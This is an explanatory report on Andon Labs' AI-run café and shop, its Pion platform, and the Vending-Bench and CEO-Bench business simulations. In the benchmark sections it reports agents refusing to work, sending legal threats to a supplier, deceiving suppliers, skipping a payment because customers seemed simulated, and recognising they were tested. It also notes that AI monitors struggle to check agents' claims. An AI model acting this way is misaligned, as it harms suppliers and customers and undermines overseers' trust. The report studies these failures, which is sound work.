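Mona's café opened on 18 April 2026 in Vasastan, a central district of Stockholm, according to Business Today (2026). Andon Labs told Mona to try to run the café profitably, be friendly and easygoing, and work out the details by itself. Mona could ask for new tools.

Mona arranged contracts for electricity and internet and obtained permits for food handling and outdoor seating, according to Daily Sabah. It also designed the menu, found suppliers and hired baristas, whom it instructed through Slack. Much of this work meant dealing with organisations outside Andon Labs. An agent couldn't have practised that in an office where Andon Labs' own staff answered its emails to suppliers.

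Mona's purchases were much less sensible. It ordered thousands of rubber gloves for a few workers, according to Futurism. It also bought 120 eggs, although the café had no stove. When the staff told Mona they couldn't cook the eggs, it suggested using a high-speed oven, and they replied that the eggs would probably explode.

Fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, so Mona ordered 22.5 kg of canned ones for the café's fresh sandwiches. The baristas displayed Mona's strangest purchases to customers on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame". Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, found these stories amusing but objected to the burden that such experiments put on outsiders, such as suppliers who have to deal with Mona's muddled orders without having agreed to take part in a test.

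### Did business boom?

The café made 44,000 Swedish kronor (roughly $4,700) in sales in its first two weeks, according to Sensemaker. PYMNTS based its mid-May headline about booming business on those two weeks. Around the same time, the Associated Press reported that the café had made $5,700 in sales since opening and that less than $5,000 of Mona's $21,000 was left. By those figures, the business seemed to be in serious trouble.

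Both accounts cover the same few weeks. PYMNTS looked at sales, while the Associated Press also reported that Mona had used more than $16,000 of the budget, nearly three times its sales. If the café's revenue went back into the same account, total spending was closer to $22,000. Some of this must have gone to one-time purchases, so the early loss doesn't show what an ordinary month would cost.

The early sales weren't typical either. Many customers came because an AI ran the place, the student Urja Risal told Euronews (2026). Mona also made deals with other businesses and held events for people interested in AI agents. It ran one event at a loss to get exposure, according to Distill Intelligence's *Latest Andon Labs News & Updates*. That could be a good investment for a new café, but only if enough guests return as paying customers.

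Sales had evidently fallen by November. The early sales of 44,000 kronor in two weeks come to about 3,100 a day, or around 45 purchases if the average customer spent 70 kronor. Tuutti reported fewer than ten purchases on most days in November. Even if a quarter of the early sales came from deals and events, ordinary trade would still have fallen by more than 70%.

Nine purchases at 70 kronor bring in 630 kronor, less than a barista's pay for a full shift. The café was still open in mid-November, so Andon Labs has almost certainly added to the original budget.

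### Why the agents forgot

Hanna Petersson, a member of Andon Labs' technical staff, blamed Mona's repeat orders on its limited context window, Futurism reported.

Suppose Mona orders gloves on Monday. The order and the supplier's confirmation are in the context window, the text that the model reads, so on Tuesday it can still tell that gloves are coming. Over the following days, messages from baristas, invoices and other orders fill the window, and Monday's order drops out. When Mona next reviews supplies, nothing in the window mentions gloves, so it orders them again. A human manager would notice the boxes in the storeroom, but Mona finds out about them only if somebody tells it or it checks a record.

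Showing the model a stock list before each order can largely solve this. It is a little surprising that Mona could still buy thousands of gloves, since Andon Labs also worked on Anthropic's office shop, which already had an inventory system.

Forgetting earlier orders doesn't explain all the bad purchases. When Mona ordered eggs, it either didn't know that the kitchen had no stove or didn't connect this with cooking them. The canned tomatoes were also a mistake of judgment, because they keep much longer than fresh ones but don't belong in a fresh sandwich.

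Luna's memory failed in a different way. It had written an employee handbook under which three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would lead to a formal written warning, and repeated lateness could lead to dismissal. Andon Labs wrote that the handbook then "disappeared" from Luna's memory, but Luna recovered the rules when asked to search for them, so they must still have been stored somewhere.

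Luna may have had no reason to look for them. A worker who writes that they will be 20 minutes late doesn't mention a handbook from April. A model trained to be helpful is likely to answer kindly and move on. If it has also lost track of the earlier messages, it has little reason to treat the tenth late arrival differently from the first.

A larger context window would help, but it wouldn't guarantee that the model uses the right page. An ordinary attendance program, with no language model, would be more reliable for this. It could count late arrivals and send Luna the relevant rule after the third one.

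### The dismissal of August 2026

The worker Luna eventually recommended dismissing had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. At that rate, the formal warning would have been due after about four shifts.

Stan reported that Luna gave the worker increasingly serious warnings and arranged more training, but took no step that affected the worker's contract. This was close to what Luna had promised in April in *On Running a Real Business*, where it wrote that it could "technically" fire people but would first try to work with them. Meanwhile, the late arrivals sometimes left the shop closed for hours.

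The worker also asked to buy snacks with the company card. Luna agreed and then reversed its decision, but the worker bought them anyway. Another time, the worker told Luna that they were going to a store while nobody else was in the shop. Luna told them to "STOP", according to Barmann.

Andon Labs eventually stepped in by asking Luna to do "a deep memory search" for its guidelines, and then to consider whether the worker was "really the right fit". Luna found the policy and recommended ending the worker's employment. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out, with Luna handling some of the process, including telling the worker and the other staff.

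The second request was a leading question, since asking whether someone who is constantly late is "really the right fit" more or less suggests the answer. Andon Labs was also the legal employer and already knew about the lateness, so it might well have dismissed the worker without asking Luna. The company acknowledged that it had to remind Luna to act, but called this the first time, to its knowledge, that an AI boss had fired a person.

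Andon Labs then replayed the situation with other models. The most advanced ones reached the same verdict, while weaker ones were more hesitant, according to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026). If the replays included the same leading question, they show only that strong models will agree to a well-supported dismissal when someone raises it, not that they would have noticed the problem on their own, which Luna failed to do.

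It isn't certain which model made the recommendation. Stan names Claude Sonnet 4.6, but The Star names the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Andon Labs may have upgraded Luna after the shop opened, in which case Stan probably named the original model.

Luna was in more of a hurry to find a replacement. It recommended a candidate who was possibly underqualified and had missed the first interview. This was a strange choice for a shop that had just lost a worker over reliability. Luna may have focused on the most immediate problem, filling the empty shifts.

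The shop in OECD's *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* (2026) had been losing money since April, before the AI manager dismissed an employee. The dismissal probably helped, if anything, because the employee had kept the shop closed for hours and cost it sales. The entry's longer headline, however, presents the losses as a result of the dismissal.

When the shop opened, Andon Labs promised that "no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone". The human review kept that promise, at least formally, but it protected staff only to the extent that the reviewers would have rejected a bad recommendation. This case didn't test whether they would, because most employers would have dismissed someone with the same record.

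Lukas Petersson, one of the company's founders, said that a human boss would have acted much sooner, and that the trial didn't show AI managers to be more ruthless. He was more worried about later models, which he said developers were increasingly training to be ruthless and follow goals. An AI manager that loses track of its own rules is bad for the business but fairly safe for its staff. Workers may need stronger protection than Luna's staff did if a later model applies every rule and gives profit a higher priority.

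### What it is like to work for Luna and Mona

Luna watches the shop through security cameras and can hear conversations there. During Lee's visit, it gathered from conversation that a reporter was in the store and reacted enthusiastically. Lee was startled to find that it was listening.

Luna would know very little about the shop without cameras. A human manager also sees and hears the staff, but takes breaks and forgets most of what they overhear, whereas software can store all of it. Workers should at least know what the system records and who can read it later. So far Luna hasn't been a very effective supervisor, since it took weeks or months to deal with someone who was late for most shifts.

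Luna also misread photos of the shop floor, repeatedly mistaking a built-in electrical cover for a loose coaster and asking a clerk to remove it. The clerk sometimes ignored Luna's requests to check something in the back because he didn't want to leave the sales floor unattended. He was probably right, and his judgment kept some of Luna's bad instructions from doing harm.

The same clerk told *IEEE Spectrum* that Luna was a "decent manager" and praised its flexibility when employees needed time off. Johnson told ABC7 News that working with Luna had been "as good as it can be". Schäfer's *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* also describes the staff as satisfied. Luna's leniency helps explain both the employees' praise and the 17 late arrivals.

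These are the opinions of very few people, whom Andon Labs pays guaranteed wages whether or not the shop sells anything. Staff whose wages depended on the agent's decisions might have been more concerned about its order of a thousand toilet-seat covers.

The café's "Hall of Shame" suggests that Mona's staff could make fun of their manager without much fear. Petersson also said the café had passed a labour inspection, according to Fortune (2026). That is a good sign about working conditions, though an inspection checks whether an employer follows the rules, not how well the manager does the job.

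### Research or marketing?

Barmann calls Andon Market a stunt and admits that writing about it serves Andon Labs' interests. The SFGate reporter objected that the experiment wasn't set up to give proper results. Both criticisms have merit. The shop has brought a lot of press coverage to a company whose main business, according to Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*, is testing models for AI companies before release.

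Andon Labs says it runs these businesses to record how AI agents fail, measure how much independence they can handle and develop safeguards for AI employers. One founder said the company wants to find out whether AIs can run stores, not "to prove that AIs should." Hanna Petersson told the news agency AFP that the company wants to see what ethical questions arise before AI managers become common, as Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?* reported.

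The company's record gives this answer some support. It published the stories of the eggs, the forgotten handbook and the applicants who didn't know they were talking to an AI. A firm interested only in good publicity would have kept at least the last of these quiet. But funny failures also attract attention, so the company gave up little by publishing them.

Full accounts, including rent, wages and AI tokens, would be more useful evidence, as would a log of which decisions people approved or changed. When someone on the forum Hacker News asked for such a log in April, Luna replied with examples, writing that no person had approved its orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards in advance. But Moneywise reported that Andon Labs' staff still approved significant purchases. Luna may well have chosen most of the stock alone while people controlled the largest bills, and a log would show which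 spending needed their approval.

The trials are probably both marketing and research. They are good evidence of particular failures, such as lost memories and hidden identities, because these don't depend on how many customers visit. They are much weaker evidence about whether an AI can run a profitable shop, because publicity brings in curious visitors at first, the phone system puts off ordinary buyers, and Andon Labs can keep both businesses open for as long as it is willing to pay.

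### Pion, a platform for other people's businesses

In September 2026 Andon Labs opened the software behind its own businesses to outsiders. The platform, Pion, lets a person hand an existing company or a new idea to agents that work over long periods. The agents can use email, phones, bank accounts, a web browser and secure computers for running programs. Andon Labs released Pion as a research preview with a waiting list so it can decide how many businesses to admit.

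Its stated reason was to run more experiments, in more kinds of business, than it could manage alone. This would help with a weakness of the shop and café experiments, which cover only two businesses, both with high rents. An online company needs neither premises nor baristas, and many could start at the same time under similar conditions.

In the announcement, Andon Labs also acknowledged that both the shop and the café were losing money, and blamed high rents and wages. According to technews (2026), in *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由*, the company wrote that both businesses had improved considerably with each better model and that it expected them to become profitable eventually. This was the company's own impression, though the improvement may be real. The café's low sales in November suggest that better management hadn't yet brought in more customers.

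Andon Labs' larger concern is whether AI systems will be able to gather money and other resources without human help. It thinks well-behaved agents under human supervision could make goods cheaper and start useful businesses, but a badly behaved one could spend its earnings on its own aims. The company accepts that large numbers of unattended businesses would cause more accidents, and argues that strong automatic monitoring must be in place first.

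That is a sensible order, but Pion gives outsiders access while such monitoring is still hard to do well. In 2025, the AI monitors on Andon Labs' vending machines often couldn't tell whether an agent's statement was true. The company's staff could catch some problems themselves when they had seven machines, a shop and a café to watch. With hundreds of businesses on Pion, they would have to rely much more on software and on owners who may know less about AI agents than the staff do.

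The agents on Pion aren't yet good at making money. Andon Labs used the platform to test three leading models in late 2026, and all 15 small businesses the models ran lost money over 77 hours (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*).

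## How do models score at running a simulated vending business?

Andon Labs' simulated vending business runs a model through up to a year of trading in a few hours or days. In a real shop, it takes months to learn whether a manager is any good, and nobody can rerun those months with a different model. In the simulation, every model faces the same rules, and the only expense of a bankruptcy is the tokens used. Anthropic described its own office shop as the "logical next step" after this simulation.

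Scores have nearly tripled since late 2025, but the best model made only about a quarter of what Andon Labs thinks a good strategy could earn.

### The first version

Backlund and Petersson (2025) designed *Vending-Bench* to measure long-term coherence, meaning the ability to keep pursuing a goal sensibly over thousands of steps. They chose a vending machine because each part of the job, such as ordering crisps, is easy for a language model. If the business fails, it is probably because the model lost track of what it was doing.

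The agent started with $500 and paid a daily fee of $2. It could search the web, email wholesalers and check its balance. A second agent, standing in for a human assistant, filled the machine's 12 slots, changed prices and collected cash. The wholesalers were real companies, but OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote their replies using information about each company from the web.

Each action took between five minutes and five hours of simulated time. A run ended after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent failed to pay the fee for ten days in a row. The software then added up the agent's cash, the money still in the machine, and the wholesale value of unsold goods. Each model had five runs. One person also played once, for five hours, without preparation.

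| Player | Average net worth | Worst run | Average items sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 1,560 |
| o3-mini (OpenAI) | $907 | $369 | 831 |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | 344 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google) | $594 | $439 | 375 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 23 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 258 |

Sonnet and o3-mini both beat the person on average, but o3-mini did so only because it had more time. Runs were limited by the number of messages, not days, so their lengths varied. The person's run lasted 67 days. Based on the paper's figures for when sales stopped, o3-mini's runs averaged about 107 days and Sonnet's about 124. The person therefore gained around $5 a day, o3-mini less than $4 and Sonnet about $14.

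Sonnet led, but it was unreliable. It increased its net worth in three of its five runs and sold nothing in at least one. In its best run, it tracked each product's stock and average daily sales, and worked out that weekends were busier, which the person never noticed. But much of its net worth in that run was goods in storage. When the machine ran low, Sonnet ordered new products instead of restocking it with those goods. Only one of the ten runs by Sonnet and o3-mini ended with more than $500 in the bank.

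The person told Backlund and Petersson that their own risk of going bankrupt was very low, no matter how many times they played. That is believable, but one run isn't enough to confirm it.

### How the agents broke down

Most of the failures began with a small misunderstanding about deliveries. A supplier's email gave an expected arrival date. On the morning of that date the agent assumed the goods had come and told its assistant to put them in the machine. The goods often arrived later in the day, so the assistant reported an error. The agents tended to treat the error as a crisis, where a person would have checked again that evening.

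In Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run, the agent looked for a support team that didn't exist, and after about two weeks it announced that the business had closed. It then noticed that the $2 fee was still leaving its account and reported this to the FBI as an "ongoing automated cyber financial crime". From then on it refused to do any work, though it still had most of its $500, saying the business was dead and only the police could deal with it.

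Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its storage once, before a delivery arrived, and concluded that the supplier had cheated it. It emailed the supplier every day, at first setting a 30-day deadline for legal action and by the end demanding $30,926.50 within one second. In o3-mini's worst run, the agent forgot the correct format for tool calls and spent about 1,300 messages saying it would move on to the next day, but never did.

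A few agents recovered. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example, gave up, then started writing a story about a despairing vending agent that checks its inbox one more time. While writing it, the model concluded from the date on a delivery email that the goods had arrived, and went back to selling.

The agents could see only the last 30,000 tokens of their history, but Backlund and Petersson found that this limit did not explain the breakdowns. GPT-4o mini did worse with a memory of 60,000 tokens than with 10,000. Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its memory filled, while Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped 86 days before its memory filled. Across nine models, the correlation between the day the memory filled and the day sales stopped was only 0.167, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means a perfect one.

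This is good evidence that a full memory doesn't by itself trigger a breakdown. Forgetting could still do harm if an agent loses a fact it needs, such as that it has already placed an order.

Another experiment varied the daily fee. With a fee of $5, GPT-4o mini never lasted 100 days. Without a fee, it had more money to work with but didn't sell more, because it tended to get stuck waiting for the next day.

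### How Vending-Bench 2 works

Andon Labs released a harder version, Vending-Bench 2, in late 2025. The new version draws on the company's experience with real machines, where suppliers and customers had caused much of the trouble. It also gives agents better tools for notes and reminders. The system prompt tells the agent to maximise its bank balance over one year and warns that it will get no help. The year then goes roughly like this:

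1. The agent starts with $500 and an empty machine in San Francisco.
2. It searches the internet for suppliers, emails them, haggles over prices and pays for an order. Honest suppliers start high and come down. Dishonest ones quote absurd prices or change the deal after agreeing to it.
3. The goods arrive at a storage site, sometimes late. The agent moves them to the machine and sets the prices.
4. The software works out each day's sales from the price, the weekday, the season and the weather.
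5. Card payments reach the bank within a day. Cash stays in the machine until the agent collects it.
6. The software deducts the $2 fee. If the agent can't pay it for more than ten days in a row, the run ends.
7. At any point a trusted supplier may go out of business, or an unhappy customer may demand a refund.
8. After a year, only the money in the bank counts. Andon Labs normally runs each model five times and publishes the average.

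The last rule fixes the scoring flaw that inflated Claude 3.5 Sonnet's result. Unsold stock no longer adds to the score, so a sensible agent stops buying towards the end of the year and sells what it has.

Step 4 uses the same method as the first version. For each product, a language model chooses a reference price, the usual daily sales at that price, and how strongly sales react to price changes. The software multiplies the resulting sales figure by factors for the day, the month and the weather. It rewards a varied selection, but cuts sales by up to half if there are too many options. Then it adds random variation.

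Haggling with suppliers matters so much in the simulation because it can raise profit without reducing sales. Suppose the agent sells eight bags of crisps a day at the reference price of $2.50, and each 1% price increase cuts sales by 1.5%. If the agent buys each bag for $1, it makes $12 a day. Raising the price by 20%, to $3, cuts sales by 30% to 5.6 bags, and profit falls to $11.20. If the agent instead keeps the price at $2.50 and talks the supplier down to 50 cents a bag, it makes $16 a day.

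Andon Labs reports that the best models find goods at low prices, either by haggling or by choosing better suppliers, and use their tools as steadily in the last months as in the first. Gemini 3 Pro took the lead in late 2025 mainly by looking for cheap suppliers from the start. GPT-5.1 was too trusting of suppliers. It bought cans of soda for $2.40 each and energy drinks for $6, and once paid a supplier that had gone out of business.

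A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Most current models at the top of the table finish one without anything like the FBI episode, so the score now depends much more on how well an agent trades than on whether it keeps going.

### Where the $63,000 comes from

For comparison with the $11,000 balance, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the year, according to Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the scores.

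Andon Labs calculated this figure from the most profitable product that any model had found in the first tests, a family-size bag of Doritos. It assumed that a good player could get suppliers to halve their prices and could use the first 60 days of sales to work out the best selection and prices. The calculation counts no profit for those 60 days and $206 a day for the remaining 302 days, which comes to $62,212. Adding the starting $500 brings the total to just under $63,000.

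Andon Labs considers the estimate conservative. Its real machines sell tungsten cubes for $500, and the simulation's rules don't prevent an agent from stocking something equally expensive. It also notes that people often persuade its real vending agents to give things away. The simulated suppliers are language models too, so an extremely persuasive agent could in theory get its stock for free, and the score has no upper limit.

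In other respects the estimate is generous. Andon Labs already knew which product had sold best and how the sales formula worked, while a new player would have to find out both. The published reasoning doesn't mention refunds, late deliveries or money lost to dishonest suppliers. The player would also have to sell more than 50 bags a day for ten months, if each bag brought in $4 more than it cost.

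Epoch AI concludes that even top models capture "only a small fraction of skilled-human performance". That goes a little too far, because the $63,000 figure was calculated, not earned by a person playing the game. Testing a few experienced vending operators with the same tools over the same simulated year would set a much better standard. Without such a test, the estimate is useful mainly as a fixed reference point for comparing models.

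### The scores so far

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) added three models to the leaderboard on 24 September 2026, with six runs each instead of the usual five. The first five models in the table below each set a record. The last three were newer than Claude Opus 5 but didn't beat GPT-6 Astra.

| Model | Date | Average final balance | Share of $63,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
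| Gemini 3 Pro | Late 2025 | $5,478 | 8.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | $8,018 | 12.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Spring 2026 | $10,937 | 17.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | $11,182 | 17.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | $15,515 | 24.6% |
| GPT-6 Sol | September 2026 | $14,428 | 22.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | September 2026 | $10,537 | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | $9,235 | 14.7% |

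Opus 5 set its record of $11,182 in the version where each model runs its machine alone, although TechRepublic described the record as the result of competitive trading.

Claude Fable 5.2 joined the list in November and ranked only 12th, according to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. Its balance would be between about $7,500 and $8,000 if no other new model had entered the top 12 since September, and somewhat higher if others had.

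The record rose by about $10,000 in the roughly ten months between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-6 Astra, or about $1,000 a month. Andon Labs fits a straight line through all the record scores and gets $822 a month. GPT-6 Astra gained about $41 a day over the simulated year, a fifth of the $206 in the estimate.

It is much harder to say when a model will reach $63,000. That will happen in the middle of 2031 if the record keeps rising by $822 a month, but before the end of 2027 if it keeps multiplying at the rate of those ten months, when it grew 2.8 times. The straight line accounts for 95% of the variation between past scores (R² = 0.95), but this is weak evidence that the growth is linear, because records can never go down and a rising line will usually fit them fairly well.

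Progress has also been uneven. Opus 5's record beat Opus 4.7's score by only $245, which could easily have been luck, since Andon Labs gives a margin of $2,094 either way for Opus 5 and $1,181 for Opus 4.7. GPT-6 Astra's lead of $4,333 over Opus 5 is larger than the margins for Astra and Opus 5 combined, so it probably reflects a real improvement.

Andon Labs put Chinese models about 111 days behind Western ones. The best Chinese model in September, GLM-5.2, averaged $8,314, more than the February record. Andon Labs also found the Chinese models improving faster, by $1,047 a month, and projected that they would catch up in October 2027. The projection assumes that both trends stay linear for another year.

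### Why did some newer models do worse?

Newer models don't always score higher. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 came out in May and June 2026, but neither was in the top ten that September. Each therefore averaged less than $7,343, at least a third below Opus 4.7's balance.

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) lists mistakes that the company had seen in much weaker models. Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 had, and in one run it paid more than $9,000 for a supplier's "membership". It accepted prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated, and often left the machine mostly empty. It rewrote the same strategy document around 100 times per run and kept a dozen overlapping notes under names such as "endgame_plan" and "ENDGAME_PLAN".

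Opus 4.8 may have scored lower than Opus 4.7 partly because it reasoned too much. Andon Labs ran it at maximum reasoning effort, and it wrote about five times as much reasoning as Opus 4.7 did on the same setting. The reasoning filled the context window, so the software had to compact the history, replacing older parts with a shorter summary, more than twice as often as for Opus 4.7. Each summary may have dropped details such as which supplier had cheated the model. When Andon Labs lowered the effort by one level, the score rose a lot but still didn't reach Opus 4.7's.

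This result is hard to reconcile with the 2025 finding that a longer memory didn't help, but the models are very different. GPT-4o mini broke down over things it could have checked at any time, while a model that trades competently all year has much more worth remembering.

Honesty is another possible explanation. Opus 4.8 gave up most of the deceptive tactics that Andon Labs had seen in earlier Claude models, and an agent that won't invent a cheaper rival offer has less bargaining power, which might explain some of the higher prices. Honesty can't explain the empty machine or the payments to swindlers. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) also reported that Fable 5 went back to deceiving suppliers and still did worse than Opus 4.7, which is strong evidence that honesty wasn't the main cause.

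Nor does too much reasoning explain Fable 5's result. Its scores were about the same at every level of effort.

Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8, which describes the model's tests, also lists poor resistance to hostile agents among the model's weaknesses. This explains the scam payments better than the other explanations do. Opus 4.7 had avoided most such scams, so something in the later training probably made Opus 4.8 more trusting. Developers train a model for many purposes at once, and making it better at programming or more polite can make it worse at something else. Fable 5 set a record on another Andon Labs test, Blueprint-Bench, in the same week that its vending results were disappointing.

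The drop from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 was smaller, at $1,947. This is less than the margin of error for Opus 5 alone, so it may be due to chance.

### What can a score predict about a real shop?

A low score is probably a reliable warning that an agent would run a real business badly. An agent that pays a swindler $9,000 in a simulation, or leaves its machine empty for weeks, would likely make the same mistakes with real money, since real suppliers and deliveries cause more confusion than simulated ones.

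A high score in the simulation is only weak evidence that a model can run a real shop. In the first version of the test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet started with $500 and more than quadrupled it on average. A few weeks later, the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost money running a shop in Anthropic's office, where customers haggled and played jokes. At the time, the test simulated customers with a formula that lowered sales when prices rose, and the model never had to handle their requests.

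Customers in Vending-Bench 2 demand refunds, but they don't spend hours trying to convince the agent that it is a Soviet vending machine, as people have done with a real one. Costs are also unrealistically low. The machine fee is $730 a year, about a tenth of one month's rent at Andon Market. An agent that stocks ordinary snacks at ordinary prices will always sell some, whereas the 15 online businesses on Pion had no guaranteed sales.

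Skill at haggling probably transfers least well to a real business. Haggling has a large effect on the score, but the agent haggles with another language model, which may lower its prices in response to arguments that a real wholesaler would ignore. A real wholesaler might also refuse to halve its prices for a customer with one vending machine.

A final balance also reveals little about why an agent succeeded or failed. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer test in which an agent runs vending machines at several sites, therefore measures different parts of the job separately. An owner choosing a model for a real shop would want these separate measurements, because a model that loses money to bad suppliers could work well with a fixed list of approved ones, while a model that forgets to restock needs different help.

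Models increasingly recognise that they are being tested. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 often realised they were in a simulation. Fable 5.2 also remembered the original paper. According to 新智元, it recalled that every product had a price elasticity, a reference price and a base level of sales, which matches the formula.

This knowledge ought to be an advantage. The paper doesn't give the numbers for each product, but an agent that knows the formula can estimate them with a few planned price changes, more neatly than a shopkeeper could with real customers. So a model might score high partly because it had read about the test.

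Fable 5.2 apparently gained little from it. It took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and customers' complaints for exam questions, and suspected that the companies it traded with were fake. It placed only small orders, so it missed the wholesale discounts, and it haggled weakly. 新智元 pointed out that the model was partly right, because Andon Labs deliberately puts dishonest and failing suppliers into the simulation. But the suspicion hurt its business, and with real suppliers the same model might order more boldly and earn more, so its 12th place may understate its ability.

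Recognising that it is in a test can also make an agent careless about people. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because "customers are part of the simulation anyway". It might well pay a real customer, but the score doesn't measure that, and a model running a real shop could also mistake its customers for part of a test.

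## Can models run a simulated company?

The head of a larger company often has to spend money months before finding out whether it was a good idea, whereas a vending machine operator can sell stock within days of ordering it. Two simulations test language models on decisions with these longer delays. In the harder one, from 2026, the best models multiplied their starting money in some runs and went bankrupt in others.

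### GPT-4o in charge of a car company

In 2024 researchers at Cambridge Judge Business School had 344 people play the chief executive of a car company, then gave the same game to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The human players were students at Central and South Asian universities and senior executives at a South Asian bank. According to The Lowdown Blog's *Can Gen AI Really Outperform Human CEOs* (2024), a repost of the researchers' article in *Harvard Business Review*, the game used real data on American car sales and prices, and each round stood for a financial year. Players had to raise the company's market value while keeping a simulated board from firing them.

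GPT-4o outperformed the top two students and two executives on nearly every measure. It designed appealing cars while keeping costs down, and it was three rounds ahead of the best student in market share and profitability.

But the board dismissed GPT-4o sooner than it dismissed the students. The game included sudden shocks, such as a market collapse modelled on the Covid-19 pandemic, in which demand shifted, prices fell and supply chains came under strain. The best students kept inventories low, avoided rigid contracts and grew cautiously. GPT-4o kept pushing for growth and profit after its early successes, so it had little room to adapt. Entrepreneur quoted Mudassir, one of the researchers, as saying that GPT-4o "was not very good at handling abrupt changes".

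The article suggests that such shocks call for human intuition and foresight. But the weakness was hardly specific to AI, since the board also dismissed the executives sooner than the students, and the article blames the same overconfidence.

Four people are too few to show how GPT-4o compares with managers in general, although picking top players from such a large group set a high standard. The researchers' start-up, Strategize.inc, made the game and was developing similar simulations for companies, so they had a commercial interest. Cambridge Judge Business School publicised the claim that AI could "significantly outperform" human chief executives in tasks such as product design and marketing. The article gives the game's plentiful, good data as one reason for GPT-4o's success. The claim may be true under those conditions, but many real companies don't have such data.

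### How CEO-Bench works

A newer simulation, *CEO-Bench*, hides much more from the player. Chen, Narasimhan and Liu (2026), of Princeton University, released it in June. It puts an AI agent in charge of NovaMind, a fictional start-up that sells software subscriptions. NovaMind starts with $1 million and no customers and runs for 500 simulated days. The score is the cash left at the end, but if the balance ever falls below zero, the company goes bankrupt and the run stops.

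The agent can take any number of steps in each simulated week. Its 34 tools let it set prices, buy advertising, fund research, negotiate with large customers and post on social media. It can also search a database of 19 tables, including orders, cancellations and support tickets. It does all this by writing Python programs, so it can, for example, select thousands of customers by payment history and offer them all a discount at once.

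Money spent on growth comes back slowly. If the agent advertises to one of the 26 customer groups, it pays for the ads that day. The number of people who sign up depends on the company's reputation, the season, the economy, chance, and how well that advertising channel works for that group. Customers then pay every 30 days unless they cancel.

Product development can take even longer to pay off. Daily spending improves the product a little at a time, with diminishing returns. For work aimed at a single customer group, the daily gain is proportional to log(1 + *x*/5,000), where *x* is the day's spending in dollars, so doubling the spending from $5,000 to $10,000 raises the gain by only 58%. Larger research projects vary unpredictably in when they finish and how much they improve the product.

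Each customer has a maximum price and a minimum acceptable quality, which rises with the price, but the agent can't see either. On billing day, an ordinary customer compares the plans, picks the one that exceeds the required quality by the most, and cancels if none is good enough. Outages, unanswered support requests, tight usage limits and advertisements inside the product all make the quality seem lower. The agent has to infer customers' requirements from their complaints and cancellations, or pay for market research that arrives late. Some customer groups don't appear until the agent pays for research to find them.

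The market also keeps changing. Competitors occasionally launch better products, which raises customers' expectations. They can also copy 20% to 50% of the improvements the agent has built up, although improvements for one customer group are harder to copy than general ones. Competition is a large part of the difficulty, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 did much better when the researchers removed it. Demand also changes with booms and slumps, which the agent learns about only from delayed reports.

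Fixed formulas decide what customers do. According to The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital*, the researchers used them to avoid a weakness they saw in Vending-Bench, where a supplier simulated by a language model may reward an agent for unrealistic promises.

### The scores, and why the June figures are out of date

In June, only three of fourteen models finished their best run with more than the starting $1 million. Claude Fable 5 ended with $47.15 million, Claude Opus 4.8 with $27.8 million and GPT-5.5 with $21.3 million. A simple program that followed fixed rules and used no language model came next, with $15.76 million.

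*AI老板500天模拟经营* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 金融界, reports that two of Fable 5's three runs lasted the full 500 days, but in both, Opus 4.8 answered some requests that Fable 5 had refused. The third run ended because Fable 5 refused to continue.

The revised paper, *CEO-Bench* (2026), replaces these figures with much lower ones. It covers 16 models, each with three runs. These are some of the results:

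| Player | Final cash, best run | Bankrupt runs |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based program | $15,756,408 | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | $12,630,078 | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11,313,982 | 2 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2,399,209 | 1 of 3 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $365,346 | 0 of 3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $75,126 | 0 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $70,620 | 1 of 3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | $43,598 | 0 of 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | $33,260 | 2 of 3 |
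| Grok 4.20 | $0 | 3 of 3 |

There are still only three models that finish above $1 million, but GPT-5.6 Sol has replaced GPT-5.5 among them. None of the three beats the program any more. GPT-5.5 had $6.58 million at one point, but its best completed run ended with about $33,000.

Bad luck is unlikely to explain three such large drops at once. The program's score is the same in both versions, which suggests that the simulated market stayed the same and the way the models were connected to it changed.

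Scaffolding makes a big difference in this test. The researchers gave each model a minimal set of tools and cleared its history every simulated week, so it kept only its instructions and a file of its own notes. When they ran Fable 5 through Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol through Codex, the programming tools made by the models' developers, both models took fewer steps per simulated day and earned less. The researchers suspect this happened because the tools' instructions were written for software engineering. But taking more steps doesn't guarantee success. GLM 5.1, a Chinese model, took steps at ten times Fable 5's rate and went bankrupt in all three runs.

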